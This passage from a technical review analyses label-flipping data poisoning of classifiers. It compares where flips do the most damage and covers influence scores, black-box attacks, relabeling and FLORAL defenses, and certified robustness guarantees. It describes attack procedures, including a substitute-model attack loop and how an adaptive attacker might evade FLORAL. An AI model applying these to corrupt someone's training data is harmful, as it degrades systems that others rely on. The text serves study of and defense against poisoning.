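| Random | 0.16 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 95% |
| Furthest-first | 0.34 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 95% |
| Largest projection across | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.8 | −2.2 | 85% |

The last attack turns the boundary by about 50 degrees and does 10 points of damage. It chooses examples by their position along the boundary, which is independent of their distance from it. Its flipped points are therefore at the same distances as randomly flipped ones, so the whole gap in damage between this attack and random flips comes from the direction in which the flipped points lie.

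The other three rows show why distance from the boundary can still look important. Nearest-first barely shifts the gradient because it flips neighbors from opposite classes, whose contributions of $x$ and roughly $-x$ nearly cancel. Furthest-first shifts the gradient twice as much as random flips do. Flipping 10% of the labels this way doesn't reduce accuracy, but at about 29% the useful weight reaches zero, and beyond that the classifier's predictions are reversed. Random flips reach that point only at 50%. With limited data, furthest-first does harm at a smaller budget, because chance fluctuations turn the boundary further when the useful weight is smaller.

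The 29% threshold also holds for a linear SVM on these data, because at zero weights every example is inside the margin and the hinge loss has the same gradient condition. When Xiao and colleagues attacked linear SVMs with furthest-first flips, they had to flip 27.5% of the labels on average to reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. The close agreement is partly luck, because the threshold depends on how well the classes separate.

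### The hinge loss treats near and far points differently

The standard hinge loss doesn't split into a label-free part and a linear part, so the effect of a flip depends on the example's position. The table gives the example's contribution to the gradient.

| Score toward the correct label, $m$ | Before the flip | After the flip | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 (correct, outside the margin) | 0 | $s x$ | $s x$ |
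| Between −1 and 1 (inside the margin) | $-s x$ | $s x$ | $2 s x$ |
| Below −1 (clearly misclassified) | $-s x$ | 0 | $s x$ |

Flipping the label of an example inside the margin has twice the effect of flipping a confidently classified one. Both flips make the example push the classifier in the wrong direction, but only the example inside the margin was pushing it in the right direction before the flip.

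Suppose 20% of the examples lie inside the margin and the projection onto $u$ is again standard normal and independent of the margin. An attacker who ranks the examples by their actual effect on the gradient then takes 46% of the flips from inside the margin and shifts the mean gradient by 0.23. With random flips, the shift fluctuates by 0.028 for 200 examples and 0.0013 for 100,000.

So to push an SVM's boundary a short way in a chosen direction, an attacker does better to flip points near it. Flipping the nearest points first still did less harm than random flips in the 2012 experiments, partly because it ignores direction and flips points on both sides. Xiao and colleagues attributed its weakness to the tolerance of soft-margin SVMs. Flipping the label of an example with $m=0.2$ adds only 0.4 to the loss, so the SVM can leave it misclassified with little added loss, while flipping one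 with $m=5$ adds 6. An attacker who wants to move the boundary a long way therefore gets more from flipping distant points.

### What influence scores can and cannot rank

For logistic regression, the earlier influence formula simplifies to

$$I_i = -\frac1n\,g^\top H^{-1} s_i x_i,$$

where $g$ is again the gradient of the test loss at the clean model. An example scores highly if its push, after the model's response to it, moves the weights in the direction that raises the test loss fastest.

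The formula works well against a single test example. Rosenfeld and colleagues used it to attack a network that separates photographs of dogs and fish, retraining only the last layer. They flipped the most influential label, recalculated the scores and repeated. For more than 99% of the test images, they could change the prediction by flipping at most 23 of the 1,800 training labels (1.3%). Each image had its own set of flips, so the 99% doesn't measure how far any one set would lower the network's accuracy.

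Influence scores computed against a whole test set can miss the harm. In the example with two normal classes, the clean model already has the lowest possible test loss, so $g$ and every influence score are zero. Yet flipping a well-chosen tenth of the labels lowers accuracy by 10 points. To second order, the rise in test loss is $\tfrac12\delta^\top H^{-1}\delta$, which grows with the square of the combined push $\delta$. If $H$ is the same in all directions, twenty equal pushes in one direction do 400 times the harm of one, while twenty in unrelated directions do about 20 times. Almost all of the harm comes from the flips' combined effect, which scores for single examples don't include. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) likewise notes that, when groups of examples are removed, the individual effects add up only because of the approximation, not because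 real retraining has that property.

In practice $g$ isn't exactly zero, but its remaining value may have little to do with the worst attack. If the learner penalizes large weights and the attacker measures loss on the clean training set, $g$ points opposite to $w$. If $H$ is also the same in all directions, ranking flips by influence gives the same order as furthest-first. The evidence that high-influence flips are harmful can therefore be the same as the evidence that distant flips are harmful.

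Influence functions look more accurate in studies of removed examples. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, trained logistic regression on five datasets and removed 1,700 groups from each, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. They built most of the groups from similar examples, to make the approximation as bad as possible. The predicted and actual effects still ranked the groups in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, although the predictions were usually too small. The correlation was higher with stronger regularization. They also constructed cases where the pattern fails, so a high correlation on ordinary data doesn't guarantee a high correlation for groups an attacker has selected.

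The predictions are worst when the model has little regularization and about as many weights as examples, or more. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, corrected much of this error by dividing each example's estimated effect by $1-h_i$, where $h_i$ is the share of the curvature in example $i$'s direction that comes from that example. In one test, they added a mislabeled photograph of a truck or car to the training set and predicted the effect of removing it. The ordinary formula underestimated the effect, and the rescaled one came close. When there were many more examples than features, the two formulas agreed.

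This correction doesn't carry over directly to flips. Removing an example also removes its contribution to the curvature, which for logistic regression is $p(1-p)\,xx^\top$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. That contribution doesn't depend on the label, so a flip leaves $H$ unchanged at the clean weights. The errors for flips arise because the curvature changes as the weights move, and they can have the opposite sign from the errors for removal.

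In the example with two normal classes, the influence formula's errors can be large. At the clean weights, the curvature along the line between the class means is only about 0.0145, so the formula predicts that flipping 10% of the labels at random will move the weight from 3.3 to −8.1, which would reverse every prediction. The weight actually moves to 1.1, and no prediction changes. With 1% random flips, the formula predicts 2.2 and the true weight is 2.5. Influence is a reasonable guide to a few flips, but an attacker who can flip 10% of the labels needs to recalculate it along the way or retrain.

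### Why some attacks flip near points and others far ones

The evidence on distance from the boundary seems contradictory. Furthest-first nearly matched ALFA against linear SVMs but not against RBF ones. In Biggio, Nelson and Laskov's two-dimensional example from 2011, the harmful flips are grouped together far from the boundary, as they are in BadLabel. But the best attack on a threshold learner that minimizes training errors flips labels close to the boundary.

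Differences in the models' loss and flexibility reconcile these results. The table shows the damage, in percentage points, from flipping 10% of the labels in different places in the earlier threshold problem, where inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the true boundary is at 0.5. It compares three learners with unlimited data: one that minimizes training errors, one that fits a straight line to the labels by least squares and predicts its sign, and one that takes a majority vote among close neighbors.

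| Inputs with flipped labels | Fewest errors | Least squares | Neighbors' vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.55 (nearest-first) | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 10 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | up to 20 | 7.6 | 10 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0 | 10.4 | 10 |
| 0 to 0.05 and 0.95 to 1 (furthest-first) | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a learner minimizes the number of training errors, each wrong label it fails to fit counts as one error. Flips therefore change its boundary only if the boundary can move to fit them without adding more errors on other points than it removes.

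Least squares penalizes distant errors more heavily, so flipping the block from 0.9 to 1 moves its boundary furthest. But furthest-first selection takes half its flips from each end, so their effects on the boundary cancel and the damage falls from 10.4 points to 0, even though the flips are further out on average. For a straight boundary and a loss that grows with distance, the most harmful flips are far from the boundary and all on the same side.

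For a flexible model, the damage depends on whether the flips are grouped, not on distance as such. The neighbors' vote loses 10 points wherever the block lies, because its boundary can change to enclose any region where most labels are wrong. The same number of flips scattered at random does no damage. As before, flipping just over half the labels in a region twice as wide would do almost 20 points of damage.

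An RBF SVM is somewhere between the last two learners, depending on its settings. Furthest-first picks distant flips, but they may not form groups large enough to outvote their neighbors. ALFA retrains the model and drops flips that the new model cannot fit, so it favors groups. This would explain why optimization gained little over furthest-first when the boundary was straight and much more when it could bend.

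### Distant flips in neural networks

Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, compared near and far flips on small neural networks. They drew two-dimensional data from up to ten normally distributed classes, with 100 training examples per class, and trained a network with two hidden layers five times on each set of labels. One scheme, GapMin, mostly flipped examples whose correct class was barely more likely than the runner-up, while another, GapMax, mostly flipped examples whose correct class was far more likely. Both changed the label to the runner-up, so the schemes differed in which examples they flipped, not in how they chose the wrong label.

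GapMax did the most harm and lowered accuracy significantly with only 10% or 20% of the labels flipped, while accuracy held up under uniform flips until a much higher rate. Oyen and colleagues' explanation is that GapMax creates a false boundary far from the true one. They saw a similar pattern in five dimensions, but the difference between flips that depended on the features and flips that depended only on the class appeared to shrink as the number of classes grew.

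The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of distance from the effect of grouping. When the classes are normally distributed, the ratio that GapMax uses grows exponentially with distance from the boundary. Its flips are therefore both far from the boundary and close together, concentrated among the outermost examples of a class, where they may easily form a local majority.

Near flips also waste part of the budget if a rule flips every label in an ambiguous region. Where the correct class has a probability of 60%, flipping all the labels lowers accuracy by 20 points, from 60% to 40%. Where the probability is 100%, the same number of flips lowers it by 100 points. An attacker who flipped just enough labels to change the majority would do no less damage per flip in the ambiguous region than elsewhere, but nearest-first and GapMin keep flipping after the majority has changed.

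Zhang and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with three classes. Random flips are too sparse to affect the network much, and flips near the boundary shift it without ruining what the network learns. BadLabel's flips form clusters far from the boundaries, and the network learns complicated false boundaries around them. Their experiments don't include clusters close to the boundary or scattered flips far from it, so it is unknown how much clustering and distance each contribute.

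Flips that depend on an image's features don't always do much more damage than flips that depend only on its class. Oyen and colleagues also flipped CIFAR-10 labels according to how an image's features compared with the average features of other classes, a rule that wasn't chosen to mislead the network. They compared these flips with class-based ones, using four training methods meant to cope with wrong labels. With 40% of the labels flipped and one possible wrong class for each image, accuracy was 1 to 4 points lower with the feature-based flips than with the class-based flips for three of the methods, and 17 points higher for the fourth.

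### How strong the evidence for a shared direction is

For logistic regression and least squares, the argument is mathematical, because the labels affect training only through the sum of the pushes. For other models, the evidence comes from attacks that choose flips by direction. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi generally did more damage with such flips than with random ones, but their choice of wrong labels may explain part of the difference. They also chose new flips in every epoch, so a fixed set might not work as well.

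The preference-label experiment by Yang, Xu and Lai comes closest to testing whether the direction of flips or the size of their individual effects matters more. By their measure of divergence, flips chosen to add up toward a target changed the model almost twice as much as flips with the largest individual effects. Both kinds changed it more than random flips did.

In a flexible model such as a neural network, wrong labels on similar inputs push predictions the same way in that region, but wrong labels on dissimilar inputs mostly don't interact. Flips therefore add up when they are clustered, much as flips that share a direction do in a less flexible model.

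### An experiment to separate the explanations

Distance rules change the directions of the flips along with their distances, and optimized attacks change everything at once. A better test would keep the distances of an attack's flips and shuffle their directions:

1. Train a model on the correct labels, record every example's distance from the boundary, and run the attack.
2. Divide each class into narrow bands by distance, keeping misclassified examples in separate bands, and count the attack's flips in each band.
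3. Flip the same number of randomly chosen examples in each band. With more than two classes, also use the same mix of wrong labels.
4. Retrain on the attack's flips, on at least ten draws of these matched flips and on uniform random flips, and compare the damage.

The matched flips have the same distances and class balance as the attack's flips, but their directions are mixed. Suppose uniform flips did 3 points of damage, matched flips did 5, and the attack did 13. Distance and class balance would then explain 2 points of the 10-point gap, and the other 8 would come from which examples the attack picked at each distance. In the example with two normal classes, the matched flips would do no damage and the whole gap would remain.

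Matching on influence as well as distance would show how much of those 8 points comes from individually influential examples. For an RBF SVM or a neural network, an experimenter could also flip groups of neighboring examples at random locations within the same bands. If these random groups did nearly as much damage as the attack, the attacker would gain little by choosing where to put the groups.

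The test can't be run on furthest-first, because that rule flips every example in the outermost bands and leaves no others at the same distance to replace them with. The test requires an attack that leaves most examples in each band unflipped, which is easiest to arrange with a small budget and a large training set.

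## When the gap shrinks

The damage gap can shrink because random flips do more harm or because chosen flips do less, and only the second helps the developer. Random flips do more harm when data are scarce or the model fits its labels too closely. Chosen flips do less harm when the attacker lacks information or the developer has an effective defense.

### Many features and few examples

In experiments by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, random label flips clearly harmed an SVM only on simulated data with 300 features and just 400 training examples. A calculation for data of that size shows why the flips were harmful.

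Take the earlier example of two normal classes whose means lie $m = 1.645$ units from the boundary, so that the best possible accuracy is 95%. Suppose the learner's weights are simply the average of label times features over $n$ examples with $d$ features. Least squares learns the same direction under a very strong penalty on large weights. Random flips at rate $\eta$ multiply the useful part of this average, which points from one class mean to the other, by $1-2\eta$. The rest is sampling noise with a length of about $\sqrt{d/n}$, and flips don't reduce it. Accuracy is then about

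$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(1-2\eta)\,m^2}{\sqrt{(1-2\eta)^2m^2+d/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $t$.

Without the penalty, least squares must also estimate how the features vary together. The squared noise then grows with $d/(n-d)$ instead of $d/n$. With 300 features and 400 examples, that is 3 instead of 0.75.

| Features | Examples | Penalty | Accuracy without flips | Accuracy after 20% random flips | Damage |
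|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | None | 95.0% | 94.8% | 0.2 |
| 30 | 400 | None | 94.1% | 88.7% | 5.4 |
| 300 | 400 | None | 76.7% | 61.4% | 15.3 |
| 300 | 4,000 | None | 94.1% | 88.7% | 5.4 |
| 300 | 40,000 | None | 94.9% | 94.3% | 0.6 |
| 300 | 400 | Very strong | 92.7% | 89.2% | 3.5 |

With 300 features and 400 examples, the penalty reduces the damage from random flips from 15.3 points to 3.5. After random flips, the learner without a penalty is only 11 points above guessing, so an attacker can't do much more to it. The penalized learner is still 39 points above guessing, which leaves chosen flips much more room to do extra damage. A developer who adds regularization may therefore see the gap between random and chosen flips grow.

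The 2012 SVM study fits this pattern. Gisette and dna have the most features of its ten datasets, and they had the two lowest budget ratios with the linear kernel. On dna, random flipping needed slightly fewer flipped labels than ALFA.

Scarce data may also explain why random forests, which random flips barely affected on 8,000 digits, did worse on a smaller dataset. In *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022) trained a random forest on 1,628 descriptions of molecules. It lost 7.6 points when 20% of the labels were flipped at random and 22.4 points when 35% were. That dataset has two classes instead of ten, which also makes random flips more harmful.

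### Near the level of guessing

Neither kind of flip can do much damage to a model that is barely better than guessing on clean labels. For a better model, the gap closes once random flips reduce its accuracy to that of guessing. In a two-class problem, the damage from random flips grows faster as the share of flipped labels approaches half. For the penalized learner in the table, randomly flipping 20% of the labels lowers accuracy by 3.5 points, and flipping another 20% lowers it by a further 17.

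The worst case can also level off well before that point. Sabanayagam and colleagues computed it exactly for graph networks trained on 20 labels from the two-class Cora-ML data. For two of the network designs, the share of test predictions that a single attack could change rose by 26 to 27 percentage points with a second flip, but by only 0.8 points with a fifth. They found similar plateaus on other datasets and don't know the cause. The gap would narrow over that range if random flips kept getting more harmful, but the experiments didn't include random flips.

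### When the attacker has to guess the model

An attacker who has access to only a few examples loses most of the advantage over random flips. Not knowing the model seems to reduce that advantage much less. In *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models*, Zhao, An and colleagues (2017) had the attacker choose flips against a substitute model and then use them on a victim model it couldn't see.

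The attacker first picks a target classifier, such as one trained with every label reversed. Each training example gets a number between 0 and 1 that says how strongly the attacker wants to flip it. The attacker then repeats these steps:

1. Flip the examples with the highest numbers, up to the budget, and retrain the substitute.
2. Estimate how each label affects the angle between the substitute's weights and the target's.
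3. Adjust the numbers to make that angle smaller, and scale them back if their total exceeds the budget.

Zhao and colleagues kept the best of 50 runs. They tried five substitute models: a linear SVM, logistic regression, a least-squares SVM, a polynomial-kernel SVM, and an RBF-kernel SVM. Across eight victim models, the linear substitutes worked significantly better than the nonlinear ones.

Their two-dimensional illustration suggests why flips chosen for one model also work against others. With 100 training points, 20 flips were enough to bring each of the five models very close to the target, and the attacks on different models flipped very similar points. The flipped points formed two clusters, mostly at the extremes of the data, where wrong labels pull almost any model the same way. An attack designed for an RBF SVM can instead rely on bends in the decision boundary that depend on the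 kernel's width, and another model's boundary may not bend in the same places.

In the example with two normal classes, the attacker needs to know almost nothing about the model, because flips along any direction perpendicular to the line between the class means do the same 10 points of damage. Results on networks are similar. BadLabel's flips also harmed a network of a different design, and Lingam and colleagues did more damage with flips chosen for a linear stand-in than with flips optimized against the graph network itself. Hiding the model is therefore unlikely to shrink the gap much. But all these attackers could see the training data, and one who also had to guess the features would have trouble finding the extreme points.

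### Relabeling by neighbors

A developer can also try to undo the flips before training. Paudice and colleagues give each training example the most common label among its $k$ nearest neighbors if the share of neighbors with that label reaches a threshold. They set the threshold at one half, so the example nearly always gets the majority label. The method should catch flips far from the boundary, where a wrong label stands out among correct ones.

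The greedy retraining attack had multiplied a linear classifier's error by 2.8 to 6.0 with 20% of the labels flipped. Relabeling brought the error close to its clean level on BreastCancer and Spambase and slightly above it on MNIST. Random flips rarely improve a classifier, so the gap between this attack and random flips must also have been small after relabeling. When there was no attack, relabeling slightly raised the error.

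However, Paudice and colleagues chose $k$ using 100 correctly labeled validation examples that the attacker couldn't alter. The training set was the same size, so a developer with that many trusted labels could have trained on them instead.

The attacker also didn't expect the defense. Suppose the developer relabels each point by the majority label of its nine neighbors, and that away from the boundary all nine truly belong to the same class. If 20% of the labels flip at random, only about 2% are wrong after relabeling. An attacker who can flip the same number of labels could instead flip 80% of those in one region that holds a quarter of the data. Relabeling would then make about 98% of the labels in that region wrong, raising the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset from 20% to 24.5%. The gap would grow because the defense would remove most of the random errors but add to the chosen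 ones.

Paudice and colleagues did not study attackers who try to avoid detection or whose flips support one another, leaving both to future work. Bal and colleagues later tried relabeling on other data, and their results are consistent with the concern about such attackers.

### Training against flips

Bal and colleagues' own defense, FLORAL, exposes an SVM to new flips while it is training. In each round, it proceeds as follows:

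1. Rank the training examples by the weight $\alpha_i$ that the current SVM gives them.
2. Take the top $2k$ and flip the labels of $k$ of them, chosen at random.
3. Move the weights one small step toward fitting the resulting labels.

The next round starts from the labels the developer received, with a new set of flips. Any example's label may be flipped, so the SVM learns to depend less on any single example. If the examples with the most weight already have wrong labels, flipping them restores the correct ones. Bal and colleagues found that FLORAL undid 25% to 35% of the attacker's flips in this way.

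The table gives test accuracy at the end of training, averaged over five runs. All three methods use an RBF kernel, and the data are the two interlocking moons and the film reviews from the earlier experiments.

| Data and share of labels flipped | Plain SVM | SVM after relabeling | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moons, none | 96.8% | 88.1% | 96.6% |
| Moons, 10% | 90.0% | 89.4% | 90.7% |
| Moons, 15% | 82.3% | 82.3% | 91.7% |
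| Moons, 20% | 77.1% | 77.1% | 86.5% |
| Moons, 25% | 71.7% | 72.1% | 76.8% |
| Reviews, none | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Reviews, 10% | 90.4% | 90.1% | 90.4% |
| Reviews, 25% | 88.9% | 87.7% | 89.0% |
| Reviews, 40% | 85.8% | 70.6% | 86.4% |

Relabeling scored almost 9 points below no defense on the clean moons and gained almost nothing under attack. On the reviews with 40% of labels flipped, it scored 15 points below no defense. One would expect this if wrong labels outnumbered correct ones in many neighborhoods.

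FLORAL gained more than 9 points on the moons data at 15% and 20% flips, but at most about half a point on the reviews. The paper also compares FLORAL with RoBERTa, the language model that supplied the reviews' features. At 40% flips, RoBERTa's accuracy fell to 77.2%, while the plain SVM's was 85.8%, so most of FLORAL's 9-point lead over RoBERTa comes from using an SVM.

The experiments don't include random flips, so they can't show how far FLORAL narrowed the gap. FLORAL was more robust than the other methods against ALFA, ALFA-tilt and the greedy attack from Paudice and colleagues, but none of those attacks was adapted to the defense. An attacker who expected FLORAL could run it while searching for flips and keep those it doesn't reverse. Large, consistent clusters of flips would be a natural choice. Once an SVM fits such a cluster, the examples inside it have little or no weight, so FLORAL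 would seldom flip them back.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues point out that adaptive attackers have broken heuristic defenses of this kind before. They and others have therefore looked for guarantees that hold whatever the attacker does.

### Votes with a guarantee

A certificate's guarantee covers any flips within the budget, including random ones. In 2020, Rosenfeld and colleagues introduced the first certificate for individual predictions under data poisoning, based on a vote among models trained on randomly flipped labels. Training all those models would take too long, so they used least squares, whose scores are a fixed weighted sum of the training labels. This let them bound the outcome mathematically without running the vote.

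On the photographs of dogs and fish, the voting classifier got 81.3% of the test images right with a guarantee against 23 flips among 1,800 labels. On CIFAR-10, it got 50% right with a guarantee against 175 flips among 50,000. The protection lowers accuracy even without an attack. On handwritten ones and sevens, accuracy without an attack was 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network.

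A simpler vote gives stronger guarantees on CIFAR-10. The developer splits the training data into separate parts without looking at the labels, trains one model on each part and lets the models vote. Flipping one label can affect only one model. If 700 of 1,000 models vote "cat" and 200 vote "dog", cat leads by 500 votes. Each flip can at worst move one vote from cat to dog, which reduces the lead by two, so 249 flips cannot change the result, but 250 could produce a tie.

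Levine and Feizi introduced this method in 2021. With 1,000 parts, it certifies 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 392 flips, according to Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*. The guarantee can never cover more flips than half the number of parts, so using more parts raises the limit but leaves each model fewer training examples, here only 50.

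That trade-off is much worse on small datasets. When Gosch and colleagues divided the training labels of Cora-ML into 80 parts, accuracy fell to about 40%, compared with 79% for a single network. With 281 parts, each model had an average of four labels to learn seven classes. To address this, they have each model estimate labels for unlabeled papers, first from the citation links and then from its own most confident predictions, and train on those estimates too. The guarantee still holds because a flip can affect only one vote.

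Voting among separate models also reduces the damage from random flips. When Anisetti and colleagues randomly flipped 35% of the labels on the molecules, the damage was 22.4 points with one forest and 6.8 points with 21. Using 21 forests also lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points.

### Exact certificates

The voting guarantee assumes one flip can always change a model's vote. This is far too pessimistic for a well-regularized model trained on thousands of examples. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculate how many flips it would take to change each vote.

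They do this for infinitely wide networks, which they treat as SVMs. If $C$ is low enough, every training example gets the maximum weight $C$, whatever its label. The score for a test input is then $C$ times the sum, over all training examples, of each example's label times its similarity to the input. A flip reverses the sign of one term in the sum. Suppose the terms are 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and −4, which add up to 7. Flipping the first term lowers the sum to 1, and flipping the second as well lowers it to −5. Flipping the largest terms first is the attacker's best strategy, so no single flip can change this prediction, but two can.

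When several such networks vote, the attacker looks for the set of votes that would change the result with the fewest label flips. Suppose 8 of 10 networks vote "cat" and 2 vote "dog", and a tie counts as cat. The attacker has to change four votes. The older method would guarantee the prediction against three flips, but if each vote takes at least 50 flips to change, the prediction is actually safe against at least 199.

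| Dataset and classifier | Certified flips | Share of training labels | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and fish, randomly flipped labels | 23 | 1.3% | 81.3% of test images |
| CIFAR-10, randomly flipped labels | 175 | 0.35% | 50% of test images |
| CIFAR-10, vote of 1,000 models | 392 | 0.78% | 50% of test images |
| CIFAR-10, exact counts for 10 wide networks | 219 | 0.44% | Half the correctly classified images |
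| CIFAR-10, exact counts for 1,000 wide networks | 173 | 0.35% | Half the correctly classified images |
| MNIST, exact counts for 12 wide networks | 356 | 0.59% | Half the correctly classified images |
| MNIST, exact counts for 1,200 wide networks | 82 | 0.14% | Half the correctly classified images |

For these wide, strongly regularized networks, a few large parts gave better guarantees than many small ones. With very weak regularization, more parts helped. The figure of 392 doesn't contradict this because it came from other networks, but it shows that the choice of model matters at least as much as the certification method.

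A single wide network did even better than a vote among models. On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues could certify some of its correct predictions against up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, while the vote of 1,000 models can't certify any beyond 500. However, the low $C$ reduces clean accuracy somewhat. The networks also worked on features that another model had learned without labels, so flips couldn't affect them.

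*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) covers attackers who change features and labels together. For classifying the digits one and seven, its guarantees hold when an attacker changes up to 3.5% of the training set, but only with heavy noise added to both features and labels.

All these budgets are small compared with the 10% to 40% used in most experiments on chosen flips. At those levels, current certificates for image data don't rule out a much more harmful set of flips.

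### One prediction or the whole test set

Most of these certificates treat each test prediction separately, which overstates the possible loss of accuracy. Suppose the predictions for two test emails each depend on a different training label, and the attacker can flip only one label. Neither prediction gets a certificate, because the attacker could change either. But no single flip changes both, so the attacker can make only one of them wrong.

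The difference is large even with a single flip. Sabanayagam and colleagues allowed one flip among the 20 training labels of the two-class Cora-ML data. For GraphSAGE, a graph network, only 52.8% of the test predictions were correct and could not be changed by a flip chosen for that prediction alone. Yet no single flip could change more than about 20% of the predictions in a sample of 50 test papers.

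In their calculation for the whole test set, the worst single flip changed 13.6% of a standard graph convolutional network's predictions on average, the worst two changed 44.4% and the worst three 53.2%. The second flip added more than twice as much as the first. Some of the changed predictions may have been wrong already, so accuracy can fall by less than these percentages.

A guarantee for a single prediction is still the right kind for some purposes. Rosenfeld and colleagues give the example of a person applying for a loan or parole, who needs to know whether someone could have tampered with the decision in their own case, which a guarantee about average accuracy doesn't establish.

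### Enclosing the worst case

If a certificate guarantees a prediction against 19 flips and an attack changes it with 30, the smallest number of flips that can change the prediction is between 20 and 30. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) computes both limits for linear classifiers. In one of its examples, relabeling two training images as fours makes the classifier classify a test digit as a four.

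An attack and a certificate bound the worst case from both sides only if they apply to the same classifier. Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked an ordinary network that distinguished dogs from fish, but certified their voting classifier. Comparing these results shows the benefit of the defense, but doesn't bound the worst case from both sides for either classifier. They also attacked the voting classifier, and the number of flips they needed was reasonably close to the number they had certified.

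The same approach can enclose the damage gap. In this invented example, all four figures are for one classifier and a budget of 50 flips:

| Measurement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No flips | 92% |
| Random flips, average | 90% |
| Strongest attack tried | 81% |
| Correct and certified against any 50 flips | 70% |

The worst possible flips do at least 11 points of damage, because an attack has done that much, and at most 22, because 70% of the predictions are certain to stay correct. Random flips do 2 points, so the gap between the worst possible flips and random ones is between 9 and 20 points. A stronger attack would raise the lower limit, and a certificate for the whole test set could reduce the upper one. If the certificate guaranteed 76% accuracy, the gap could be no more than 14 points.
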